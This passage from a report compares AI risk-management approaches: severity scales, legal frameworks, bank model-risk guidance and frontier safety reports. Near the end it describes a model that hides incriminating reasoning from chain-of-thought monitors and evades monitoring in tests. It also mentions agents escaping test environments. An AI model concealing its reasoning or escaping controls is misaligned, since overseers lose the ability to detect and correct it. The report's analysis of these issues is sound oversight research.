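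A matrix also needs severity categories that mean the same thing for every kind of harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a five-point scale to compare the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT taxonomy. They asked 272 experts to rate the risks in three rounds, and the experts could revise their answers after seeing the others' reasons. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy.

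This equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. US regulators usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the scale gives financial losses far more weight, relative to deaths, than regulators do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions at each level may not be equivalent. They suggest, for instance, that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

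The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took further measures. The $100 billion threshold for catastrophe is only a fifth of the estimated annual cost of cybercrime, so if AI raised that cost by 4% for five years, the extra losses would reach the threshold without any single disaster. An expert who added up losses over time would call this a catastrophe, while one who pictured a single event might not.

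The top two risks, dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers, both had an average severity of 3.49. The panel estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophe for the first (95% interval 16.9–26.4%) and 16.6% for the second (12.0–21.6%). Risks with the same average rating can therefore differ in their chance of catastrophe, though these intervals overlap. The intervals describe uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, and the whole panel could be wrong by much more.

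### Limits that no risk may cross

An organisation can avoid ranking risks by setting a limit for each one. In the UK nuclear industry, for example, an annual risk of death above one in 10,000 for any one person is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The upper limit protects people from a very high risk even when the benefits to others would be large.

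If the AI company applied the same limits to the probability of catastrophic misuse, its estimates would range from the edge of the acceptable region to ten times the unacceptable level, so the limits wouldn't settle whether to release the model. They would also be too lenient, because they concern the risk to one person, and a €50 billion catastrophe could kill many people at once.

AI companies more often set limits on what a model can do than on the harm it is expected to cause. Anterola and colleagues cite a review that found capability limits in nine of twelve company safety policies. These limits are easier to test, but a model could cross one type of limit and not the other. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks depends on what the model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's depends on additional expected harm.

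Separate limits can also miss harms that accumulate. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that company policies typically focus on single attacks that cause large-scale harm, while cybercrime causes damage through many smaller incidents. If criminals used a model to steal €100,000 from each of 20,000 firms, they would take €2 billion, but no single theft would come near a limit of €1 billion per incident. A company could also deliberately stay under the limits by dividing one large risk into several small entries.

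Limits also don't determine which risk the company should address first if two exceed them, or whether it should improve anything once every risk is below them.

### Weighted scores

Another approach is to keep different kinds of harm apart for longer. AI Frontiers points to environmental assessment, where practitioners score health, ecological, economic and even aesthetic harms separately and give them different weights. If $s_{ic}$ is the score of risk $i$ on criterion $c$ and $w_c$ is that criterion's weight, the total is

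$$S_i = \sum_c w_c\, s_{ic}$$

The company might score its risks from 0 to 10 on expected financial loss, violation of rights and how hard the damage is to reverse:

| Risk | Money | Rights | Irreversibility | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rejections | 2 | 9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Data leak | 1 | 6 | 7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Catastrophic misuse | 6 | 2 | 9 | 5.4 | 4.6 |

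When the company swaps the weights given to money and rights, misuse drops from first place to last. Both sets of weights look reasonable, so a manager who already wanted a particular risk ranked first could probably find weights to justify it.

The weights also imply how much money a harm to rights is worth. With the first set, two more points on rights count for less than two more points on money, and nobody can judge whether that is sensible until the company says how many euros a point represents. Scoring doesn't remove the need to compare unlike harms, but it does make people state their priorities, and the company can try several sets of weights to see which rankings stay the same. In the example, its data leak never ranks first.

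### The objection from rights

Some people would object to weighing biased hiring against other harms on one scale. They would say that an applicant has a claim not to be rejected because of her sex or race, and that a benefit to someone else doesn't cancel that claim, just as giving stolen money to a hospital doesn't justify the burglary. Yet a company that minimises total expected loss could leave its hiring tool biased indefinitely, as long as the money needed to fix it would prevent more harm elsewhere.

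Critics of a single scale can also object that totals hide who is harmed. A loss of €2 million could mean €2,000 each for 1,000 people of many backgrounds, or €20,000 each for 100 women whom employers had already treated unfairly. The experts that Saeri and colleagues consulted judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and mainly held developers and governments responsible for reducing those risks. So the people who decide which losses to accept will often not be the ones who suffer them.

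The company could give extra weight to losses that fall on disadvantaged people. This partly answers the complaint about distribution but not the one about rights, because a large enough benefit elsewhere would still outweigh the discrimination.

The usual reply is that budgets force comparison anyway. If the company can afford to correct its biased model or to secure its data, but not both, somebody's rights will go unprotected either way. If it refuses to compare the two, it still has to choose, and may do so by habit or in response to whoever complains most loudly. If the company declines to spend €200,000 to prevent 40 wrongful rejections, it has in effect decided that preventing one isn't worth €5,000.

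This shows that people have to choose between protecting different rights, but not that a gain in one place makes up for a wrong in another. A doctor with one dose of medicine and two patients must choose, but she wouldn't say that saving one patient compensated the one who died. Similarly, a company that had good reasons to secure its data first might still owe the rejected applicants an apology and money.

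The budget is also partly the company's own choice. A company that can't afford to make a hiring tool fair can usually decide not to sell it. But withholding it may not protect applicants if employers go back to human recruiters who discriminate just as much.

### Rights as constraints

A possible compromise is to protect rights first and rank only the risks that remain. The company would choose the plan $z$ that minimises the total expected loss $L(z)$ without exceeding its budget $B$ or a limit $r_k$ on the violation of each right $k$:

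$$\min_z L(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{cost}(z) \le B,\quad V_k(z) \le r_k \ \text{for every } k$$

Suppose the company has €500,000. Correcting the biased model costs €300,000 and prevents €0.8 million of expected loss a year. Securing the data costs €200,000 and prevents €0.4 million. Restricting misuse costs €300,000 and halves the probability of a catastrophe. The company can afford data security plus one of the others. If fairness is a constraint, it must correct the biased model, even when restricting misuse would prevent a larger loss:

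| Probability of catastrophe | Loss prevented by restricting misuse and securing data | Loss prevented by correcting bias and securing data | What the constraint costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | €0.425 million | €1.2 million | Nothing |
| One in 10,000 | €2.9 million | €1.2 million | €1.7 million |
| One in a thousand | €25.4 million | €1.2 million | €24.2 million |

If misuse is unlikely, protecting applicants is also the best way to reduce total harm. If it is likely, the constraint leaves people exposed to a much greater danger. The company no longer needs to settle how likely misuse is before acting, but it still needs to do so to know how much extra harm the constraint allows. In this example, the company could avoid the choice by spending another €100,000, which would pay for both the correction and the restriction on misuse.

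The compromise becomes harder to apply as the list of protected rights grows. Privacy is also a right, so the company should presumably secure its data before ranking anything, which leaves no money for preventing misuse. A catastrophe that killed people would violate their rights too. If the company adds a constraint for that, it can't meet all three within its budget and has to compare them. Technical conflicts between safeguards can cause the same problem even when there is enough money.

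Each constraint also needs a numerical limit, such as a selection ratio of 0.80, because no company can guarantee that it will never wrongly reject anyone or leak a record. Choosing 0.80 rather than 0.90 means accepting more wrongful rejections in exchange for something else. The company therefore compares harms when it sets the limit, which at least lets other people challenge the comparison.

Constraints seem most useful for a few serious wrongs that the company can either keep within a limit or avoid by withdrawing the product. They are much less useful for avoiding difficult choices between rights.

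### What the calculations leave open

A formal model can rule out plans that are worse than another plan in every respect. It can also show the cost of a constraint, as in the table above, but not whether €1.7 million is too much to pay for protecting applicants from discrimination. According to Fazelpour, people often divide the work this way, with engineers calculating the best available options and somebody else choosing among them. He argues that this is a mistake because values already affect what the engineers measure.

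One of his examples is a US healthcare algorithm that used spending on patients to measure how much care they needed. Spending was an especially unreliable measure for Black patients, partly because of injustice, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The remedy in such a case is to measure need better rather than to decide how much accuracy to sacrifice.

Measuring harm in euros carries the same danger. If the company values a wrongful rejection by the lost salary, rejecting a woman from a job that pays €100,000 counts five times as much as rejecting her from one that pays €20,000, although the discrimination is the same. If the company ranked harms by these figures, it would give the least protection to applicants for the lowest-paid jobs.

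The engineers may also measure the wrong system. Fazelpour imagines a doctor who works with a prediction model on two equally common types of patient. The numbers are average losses, so lower is better:

| | First type | Second type | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Doctor | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Model 1 is better than model 2 when each is used alone. But if the doctor handles the second type of patient and the model handles the first, the team does better with model 2, with a loss of 0.45 compared with 0.475 for model 1. Similarly, a company that looked only at its hiring model could misjudge the harm, because recruiters may correct some of the model's errors and add others.

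Harms can also change after a safeguard comes into use. Fazelpour mentions lenders that equalise approval rates by lending to people who can't repay. Those borrowers may default and damage their credit records, so a measure that looks fair in the first year can widen the gap between groups later. An estimate of the loss a safeguard prevents, such as the €0.8 million for correcting the biased model, is therefore provisional, and the company would have to measure the harm again once employers and applicants had adjusted.

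## Do laws and standards join these risks or divide them?

Laws and standards partly determine which harms a company measures. The most prominent are a voluntary framework from the US government, an international standard for managing AI, and the EU's AI Act. Each covers several research areas in one risk process. Since early 2025, however, the British and US governments have focused their own work on security and given less attention to bias.

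### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary framework meant for every sector, in January 2023. NIST says more than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months. The framework covers risks that are short-term or long-term, likely or unlikely, and local or systemic, so it applies to both a biased lending model and a rare catastrophe.

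The framework has four functions, which together cover the stages of the risk process. In Govern, an organisation sets its policies and assigns responsibilities. In Map, it describes a system's context and identifies the risks. In Measure, it tests and analyses those risks, and in Manage, it decides which to reduce and how. Govern applies to the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to a single system.

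NIST also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, most of which match a research area:

| Characteristic | Closest research area |
|---|---|
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Fairness |
| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy |
| Secure and resilient | Robustness to attackers |
| Valid and reliable | Robustness to unusual inputs |
| Explainable and interpretable | Interpretability |
| Safe | Alignment, in part |
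| Accountable and transparent | None (mainly concerns the organisation) |

Alignment fits least well, because no characteristic refers directly to whether a system pursues the goals its developers intended. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI goes further in joining the areas. It puts help with making chemical weapons, leaks of personal data and harmful bias in a single list of 12 kinds of risk, and suggests more than 200 actions.

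The framework also acknowledges that safeguards can conflict, but it lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. A lender could follow all four functions and still tolerate a large gap between groups.

### The ISO standards

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares it with the NIST framework and the AI Act. The ISO standard has 38 controls under nine objectives, and accredited outside bodies can certify that an organisation meets its requirements. A certificate usually lasts three years, with annual inspections, and covers the organisation's procedures rather than individual systems.

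The guidance in ISO/IEC 23894 adapts the general risk standard ISO 31000 to AI. ISO 31000 focuses on an organisation's own objectives, but ISO/IEC 42001 partly makes up for this by requiring the organisation to assess how its AI affects individuals, groups and society.

Ziosi and colleagues point out that both AI standards mainly address narrow systems, which do one kind of task. They add that the safety practices of frontier developers often don't fit established risk standards. A lender will therefore probably find the AI standards easier to apply to a credit-scoring model than to a chatbot that customers can ask about anything.

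### What the AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. Most of its detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, and systems for purposes on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and policing. The main duties cover most of the research areas:

| Articles | Duty for high-risk systems | Research area |
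|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | All, in principle |
| 10 | Manage data quality and look for bias | Fairness |
| 11–13 | Keep documents and logs, and give users enough information to interpret the outputs | Interpretability, in part |
| 14 | Let people oversee the system | Alignment, in part |
| 15 | Make the system accurate, robust and secure | Robustness |

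The EU regulates privacy mostly through a separate data protection law. Protecting privacy can conflict with testing for bias, because a company often needs to know people's ethnicity or sex to run the test. The AI Act therefore allows developers to use sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions.

None of the duties in this table binds companies yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a law called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026. Dhiman gives most of the current timetable:

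| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans, such as on certain manipulative systems | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026, with extra time in some cases |
| New bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent | 2 December 2026 |
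| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A European employer still can't use a hiring model that discriminates unlawfully, because older equality laws also cover decisions that involve AI. But because of the postponement, the AI Act doesn't yet require the model's developer to check for such discrimination before selling it.

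One official reason for the delay was the slow arrival of harmonised standards, which explain in technical detail how to meet the Act's requirements. Once these exist, the law will presume that a company following them has met the corresponding requirements. Golpayegani and colleagues report that the full list is still unpublished although its deadline has passed. They consider several ISO standards, including 23894 and 42001, strong candidates. But the European Commission's science service complains that such standards mainly protect organisations. If so, they would probably need substantial changes first.

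### A unified taxonomy

A company that handles the three instruments separately may end up with three lists of its AI systems, three risk registers and three sets of reports. Dhiman proposed a unified governance taxonomy in August 2026 to replace these with one set of controls and evidence. It has five layers, which are the respects in which he compares the instruments:

| Layer | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act |
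|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Trustworthy AI | Responsible management of AI | Protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and harmonising the EU market |
| What it governs | The system and its social context | The organisation | Systems, and the companies that supply or use them |
| How it judges risk | Measurement in context | The organisation's own assessments | Categories fixed in advance by law |
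| Controls | Four functions | 38 controls | Bans and legal duties |
| Evidence | Risk registers and test results | Certificate and audit records | Technical documents, logs and declarations that the system complies |

The practical work falls into eight domains:

1. accountability
2. risk and impact assessment
3. data governance
4. transparency and records
5. human oversight
6. robustness, accuracy and security
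7. monitoring after release
8. suppliers and general-purpose models

Each control links to the provisions it helps meet and to the evidence for it. If the EU postpones a deadline again, the company can update one link without redesigning its whole process.

The instruments can disagree about how risky a system is. Dhiman's example is software that decides which medical scans a radiologist should see first. It may be high-risk in law even if tests in the hospital show that little risk remains. His rule is to record all the verdicts and never let a favourable measurement override the legal category. Averaging them would be a mistake. If the legal verdict is high (3), the hospital's own measurement is low (1) and the organisation's assessment is medium (2), then

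$$\frac{3+1+2}{3} = 2$$

A register that recorded only "medium" would hide a legal duty and overstate the measured danger.

The rule specifies what a company must do, but not what it should do first. The reverse disagreement is also possible, since a companion chatbot might not be on the high-risk list even though its developer finds that thousands of users have become emotionally dependent on it. The company has to pay for compliance on the medical software and may have little money left for the chatbot, where it could prevent more harm. Keeping both the legal classification and the company's own risk assessment at least lets managers see this conflict.

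The eight domains also don't match the research areas very well. Fairness and privacy have no domain of their own, and Dhiman's main example of protection against discrimination relies on the AI Act's article on data. Data checks would miss some kinds of bias, so a company that dealt with fairness only under data governance could miss a racial gap that depends on the wording of the prompt, like the one Karvonen and Marks found.

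Dhiman alone developed the taxonomy, working from documents, and acknowledges that nobody has validated it in the field. Dhiman proposes measuring how many duplicated controls it removes and how many gaps it finds, compared with separate programmes. The claimed savings are plausible but unproven until someone does this.

### One bias test under three instruments

The fictional hiring model from earlier had a selection ratio of 0.61 with its worst prompt. The same test report could serve all three instruments, but its consequences would differ:

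| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company does | Identifies groups at risk, evaluates bias and documents the results | Assesses effects on people, follows its own fairness policy and corrects failures | Examines its data for bias that could cause unlawful discrimination, and takes measures against it |
| Who sets the limit | The company | The company | The law, but without a number |
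| Who checks | Usually nobody outside | An accredited certifier | The developer itself for hiring systems, with regulators able to investigate |
| Penalty | None | Loss of the certificate | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

If the company had written a minimum ratio of 0.60 into its fairness policy, a model at 0.61 would comply. A certifier could question so low a limit, but neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework sets a fixed limit to replace it. The AI Act gives a stronger reason to act because it refers to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Still, a ratio of 0.61 or 0.80 doesn't determine whether discrimination is unlawful, which also depends on whether the employer can justify how it selects people.

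Laws and standards also assign the work to different companies. Under the AI Act, the developer that sells the hiring model must do most of the testing. An employer that uses it has other duties, such as human oversight. A bank that uses AI for credit scoring will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, while a private employer usually won't. Dhiman therefore warns against treating a certificate as proof of legal compliance. An employer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may have excellent procedures but have bought a model that its developer never tested for bias.

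### Where discrimination stands in the EU's code of practice

The AI Act has a separate set of rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones must assess "systemic risks", which the Act defines as large-scale risks specific to these models' high-impact capabilities. The definition includes harm to fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. It names four risks that they must always assess:

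- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Discrimination isn't one of the four, but an appendix includes it among examples of risks a developer should consider when looking for other systemic risks. The developer has to assess discrimination in depth only if it concludes that the risk is systemic.

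The first draft, in November 2024, listed discrimination with the main systemic risks. Later drafts made it optional, and several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested that this narrowed the law and made protection of fundamental rights voluntary. One defence of the change is that the Act defines systemic risks as specific to advanced capabilities, and discrimination arguably is not, because small, weak models can discriminate too. The high-risk rules also already cover hiring and lending.

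That defence was stronger before the high-risk rules moved to December 2027. Even after that date, a company that builds a hiring tool on another company's general-purpose model will have to answer for the tool's bias, although it may have no access to the model's internals. The model's developer could much more easily run paired tests or remove an internal signal for race. It must give companies that build on its model some technical documentation, but the code doesn't automatically require it to look for bias.

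### Britain changes its institute's remit

In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The government argued that protecting citizens from such threats was its main responsibility, and that public trust in AI would help the economy grow.

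Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that the change risked leaving many harms unaddressed. A defender could answer that Britain already has an equality commission and a data protection regulator, so a small technical institute needn't cover everything. That division of work is reasonable if the regulators can test advanced models themselves or get help from the institute. Otherwise, the people with the best access to the models won't be looking for discrimination.

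The institute does more than its new name suggests, since it also studies alignment and whether developers could lose control of their systems. "Security" here seems to mean roughly "serious enough to threaten the country". The government has divided harms by how they might affect national security rather than by their technical causes. This keeps interpretability, robustness and alignment together but leaves out one of the harms they could help to reduce.

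### The United States revises its framework

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. It also limited federal contracts to developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias" (Fortune, 2025), and said that AI for government should reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas" (IAPP, *White House unveils AI Action Plan*). The administration was thus arguing that the earlier approach had itself introduced bias.

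The plan's wider aim was to remove regulation that slowed AI development. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America’s AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) objected that the United States had little red tape to remove compared with what the EU, or even some Chinese rules, imposed.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noticed that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation, though NIST's supplement on generative AI covers it. The framework's main reference to diversity concerns who takes part in managing risk, and a separate provision covers testing for bias. A literal revision could therefore delete the reference to diversity and keep the provision on bias testing. A broader revision could remove fairness from the characteristics of trustworthy AI, which would matter much more to a company that uses those characteristics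 as a checklist.

NIST was still revising the framework in August 2026, according to its website. The existing text remains available, with a notice about the instruction. At the end of September, NIST's main AI page still listed the framework. That page is now titled *Super intelligence* because a presidential order requires federal agencies to use that term for AI.

NIST's newer work has mostly concerned security and reliability. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines guidance for systems such as power grids. It keeps the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI, but none of its eight example systems concerns bias. This is weak evidence of a change in policy, since attackers and equipment failures are the obvious worries in a power station.

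In October, NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An agent that escapes its test environment would count, unless it was following an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a document. The agencies treat such actions as instructed. A hiring agent that did its assigned task but rejected women unfairly also wouldn't normally count. A company that used this definition for its whole incident log would leave out both the security failure and the fairness failure.

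NIST's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, sought comments in November on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. But the centre has stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reports in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has no permanent leader and about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House, which supporters think could bring it more influence and money.

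Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating AI safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to privacy, civil rights and consumers. Secrecy adds to the problem, because an employer can't learn from an unpublished government test, even one that revealed something about bias.

The Action Plan still supported some of the research areas that algorithmic risk management would join. CSET reports that it also called for a research programme on interpretability, robustness and control of AI systems. Better interpretability tools could help employers find discrimination, though researchers who work for defence agencies will probably test them on other problems.

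### State and city laws

Some American state and city laws have focused on one risk. New York City's law on hiring tools covers only bias, and Colorado's original AI Act, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, concentrated on discrimination. Colorado's original Act also gave companies a possible legal defence if they followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, so a general risk process could help them under a law about discrimination.

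California's 2025 law on frontier developers focuses on catastrophes. It covers risks that a single incident, involving for example weapons, a cyberattack or a model that evades control, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It would not cover a biased model that wrongly rejected a million applicants. This limit makes the law easier to apply, but a developer can't use compliance as evidence that its model is safe in any broader sense.

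### Running one process under divided rules

An organisation can still keep one risk register if each entry records the harm, the people affected and the laws that apply. It shouldn't delete an entry when a government loses interest in that harm. If NIST removed fairness from its framework, an American employer would still face discrimination claims like those against Workday, and a company that sold the same software in Europe would still have to test it for bias from December 2027.

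Some conflicts between governments may also be smaller than they look. A paired test of résumés can detect a preference for either group, so officials who worry about opposite kinds of bias could use the same report. Governments are more likely to disagree about the remedy, especially if a company adjusts scores to equalise selection rates.

The organisation also needs to choose a unit for recording harm. In October 2026, NIST published a draft that would bring cybersecurity, privacy, supply-chain and AI risks into one portfolio. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) says that organisations could describe all these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so executives can compare them and divide the budget. The draft joins more risks than most of the instruments above, but it measures them by their effect on the organisation. Unless fair treatment is part of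 a lender's mission, its executives would see the expected cost of a lawsuit but not the much larger losses of the applicants it wrongly rejected.

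## What happens inside organisations that manage these risks together?

A company that keeps all its risks in one register still has to decide who checks the entries and who can stop a product. US banks have had official guidance on this since April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued SR 11-7. It covered model risk management, the practice of listing, independently checking and monitoring every model a bank relies on. The agencies replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, but the old text explains the steps in much more detail than the new one.

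### How a bank checks its models

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) contains the 2011 text with minor changes, in the form the agency adopted for the banks it supervises. It defines a model as any method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into a numerical estimate. A model can cause losses because it contains an error or because somebody uses it for the wrong purpose. For example, a model that accurately predicts mortgage defaults may be wrong about credit card defaults.

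The work starts with an inventory of models. Each business line may keep its own list, but one person or unit should maintain a list for the whole bank. Each entry records what the model is for, where its data come from, who is responsible for it, when validators last checked it, and any restrictions on its use. Without this list, a bank could easily miss that five of its models rely on the same faulty data.

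The bank then decides how closely to examine each model, doing more work on those that are complex, have uncertain inputs, are widely used or could cause large losses. A model that sets the interest rate on every mortgage would get a thorough review, while one that forecasts how much cash a branch needs might get a short one.

Validation is the job of people who neither built the model nor use it, and who have no stake in the verdict. They review the design and the data, and vary the inputs to see whether small changes cause large jumps in the output. They also compare predictions with what actually happened, which bankers call back-testing. Suppose a model gives each of 2,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default. The bank should expect 80 defaults and, if borrowers default independently, a standard deviation of

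$$\sqrt{2000 \times 0.04 \times 0.96} \approx 8.8$$

Between about 62 and 98 defaults would be unsurprising. If there are 120, the validators have to find out whether the model is faulty or whether, for example, a recession hit many borrowers at once.

A back-test like this can miss discrimination. Suppose exactly 80 borrowers default, 25 of the 1,000 in group $a$ and 55 of the 1,000 in group $b$. The model passes overall, although it overestimates the risk of lending to group $a$ and underestimates it for group $b$. It has probably turned away people from group $a$ who should have got loans. The bank also sees repayments only from people it approved, so back-testing can't show how many of the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

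After the bank starts using a model, staff monitor it and review it at least once a year. They also log overrides, cases where an employee reverses the model's decision. If the overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision. A fairness specialist could use the same log to check whether loan officers make more exceptions for one group than for another.

This work is of little use unless someone can act on the results. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should either avoid using a model with serious faults or tightly limit its use until the faults are fixed. Risk-control staff should have the authority to impose such limits. They can allow temporary use before validation is finished, but there should be a deadline for completing the validation.

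### What changed in 2026

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced new joint guidance from the three agencies on 17 April 2026 and withdrew the old version. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps most of the ideas but demands less:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Nearly any quantitative method, including ones with inputs based on judgement | Complex quantitative methods, but not simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
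| Banks it mainly concerns | In the FDIC's version, those with at least $1 billion in assets | Those with more than $30 billion |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Independence | Validators should have no stake in the result | Validators need enough independence to be objective, but the bank's organisational structure matters less than the rigour of the review |
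| Stopping a model | Control staff should have authority to restrict it | Limits on use are one possible control |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Consequence of ignoring it | Supervisors expected banks to follow it | No criticism from supervisors for that alone |

Supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. The new approach also lets a bank spend less time on annual reviews of trivial models and more on important ones. But a validator who wants to stop a profitable model can no longer cite official guidance that control staff should have that authority. Under the 2026 text, reviewers should have enough standing to bring about changes, so their influence depends largely on how seriously each bank takes this.

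The guidance excludes generative AI, which divides a bank's systems oddly. It covers an ordinary machine learning model that scores loan applicants, but not a language model that answers their questions about loans or an AI agent that processes their documents. The agencies explain that these technologies are new and changing quickly, and they leave each bank to choose suitable controls. They also promised to ask the industry for information about its use of AI. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, still described this request as planned in July. An article in American Banker (2026) criticises leaving bankers to work out many questions about AI, especially agents, for themselves.

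A bank that rents a language model can still borrow from the older guidance. According to the FDIC text, a bank that buys a model should test its own use of it, even when the seller keeps the code secret. It can vary the inputs and compare the outputs with those of other models. It should also have a plan in case the seller withdraws the product. The tests on the fictional hiring system, which used matched résumés and different prompts, did not require access to the model's code either.

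### Interpretability got in, fairness mostly stayed outside

The 2026 guidance gives interpretability measures a place in validation by suggesting them, for some models, as a practical way to check whether the design is sound. A reviewer can ask a developer why a simple credit formula gives points for a higher income. Nobody can go through millions of parameters this way, so the reviewer of a model that large needs other evidence.

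Guidance to banks on model risk may not cover unfairness to applicants. The 2011 guidance treats "discriminatory power", a model's ability to tell risky borrowers from safe ones, as a desirable quality. The 2026 text defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A bank could naturally read this as consequences for itself, in which case a wrongly rejected applicant counts only if the rejection costs the bank money.

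The OCC also withdrew guidance from 1997 on how to examine credit-scoring models. Its appendix dealt with "Safety and Soundness and Compliance Issues", a title that reflects the usual division of labour, in which model specialists protect the bank from losses and compliance staff make sure it obeys consumer law. US lenders still have to obey laws against discrimination, so a bank's compliance or legal team will probably keep handling fairness. Official guidance is only indirect evidence of how banks organise themselves, though, and some may well have put both kinds of specialist in one team.

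Separate reviews can be slow and can undo each other's work. Suppose a bank's validator approves a scoring model in March, and in June the compliance team finds that it rejects too many women. The developers' correction is a material change, so the validator has to test the model again. If the new version predicts defaults less accurately, the validator may object to the correction. A joint review in March would have shown both problems. At a minimum, the bank could record both teams' verdicts in its model inventory, so that neither approves a version the other has rejected.

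### What frontier developers report

Frontier developers publish safety reports, often called system cards, when they release a model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), from 3 September, lists the seven most important things to know about the safety of GPT-6 Astra. Most of them compare it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Area | Reported result | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and cyberattacks | Astra reached the "Critical" level | Stronger protections |
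| Robustness | Harder to jailbreak, and harder to mislead with instructions hidden in what it reads | None |
| Alignment | About half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour | Must pass an alignment evaluation before internal use |
| Monitoring, the closest topic to interpretability | Harder to monitor through its written reasoning | More research |
| Bias | Not among the seven points | None |

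The last row suggests that bias was not among OpenAI's main concerns at this launch. OpenAI may still have tested for it, since the overview summarises a longer system card.

"Critical" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra reached this level and OpenAI still released it, but with what a banker would recognise as a restriction on use. OpenAI announced before the launch that only a group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and that defenders would get wider access later.

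The alignment evaluation can block a model before OpenAI's own staff use it, which is earlier than most product reviews happen. This is sensible for a system that could do damage inside the company's network. But the overview doesn't give a pass mark or identify anyone who could overrule a failing result.

The results on alignment and monitoring also affect each other. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, its coding agent, and counted how often its behaviour raised a flag. Meanwhile, other tests showed that Astra can control its written chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. If $m$ is the share of tasks with misbehaviour and $d$ is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor notices, then

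$$\text{flag rate} = m \times d$$

when there are no false alarms. Flags would halve if misbehaviour fell from 2% of tasks to 1% while the monitor kept noticing 80% of it. They would also halve if misbehaviour stayed at 2% and the monitor noticed only 40%.

At least some of the improvement is probably real. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, and the model evaded monitoring mostly in tests that instructed it to. A monitor can also check what a model does, as well as the reasons it writes down. Even so, a team that saw only the alignment result would be too confident in it, which is a practical reason to have alignment and interpretability specialists review the evidence together.

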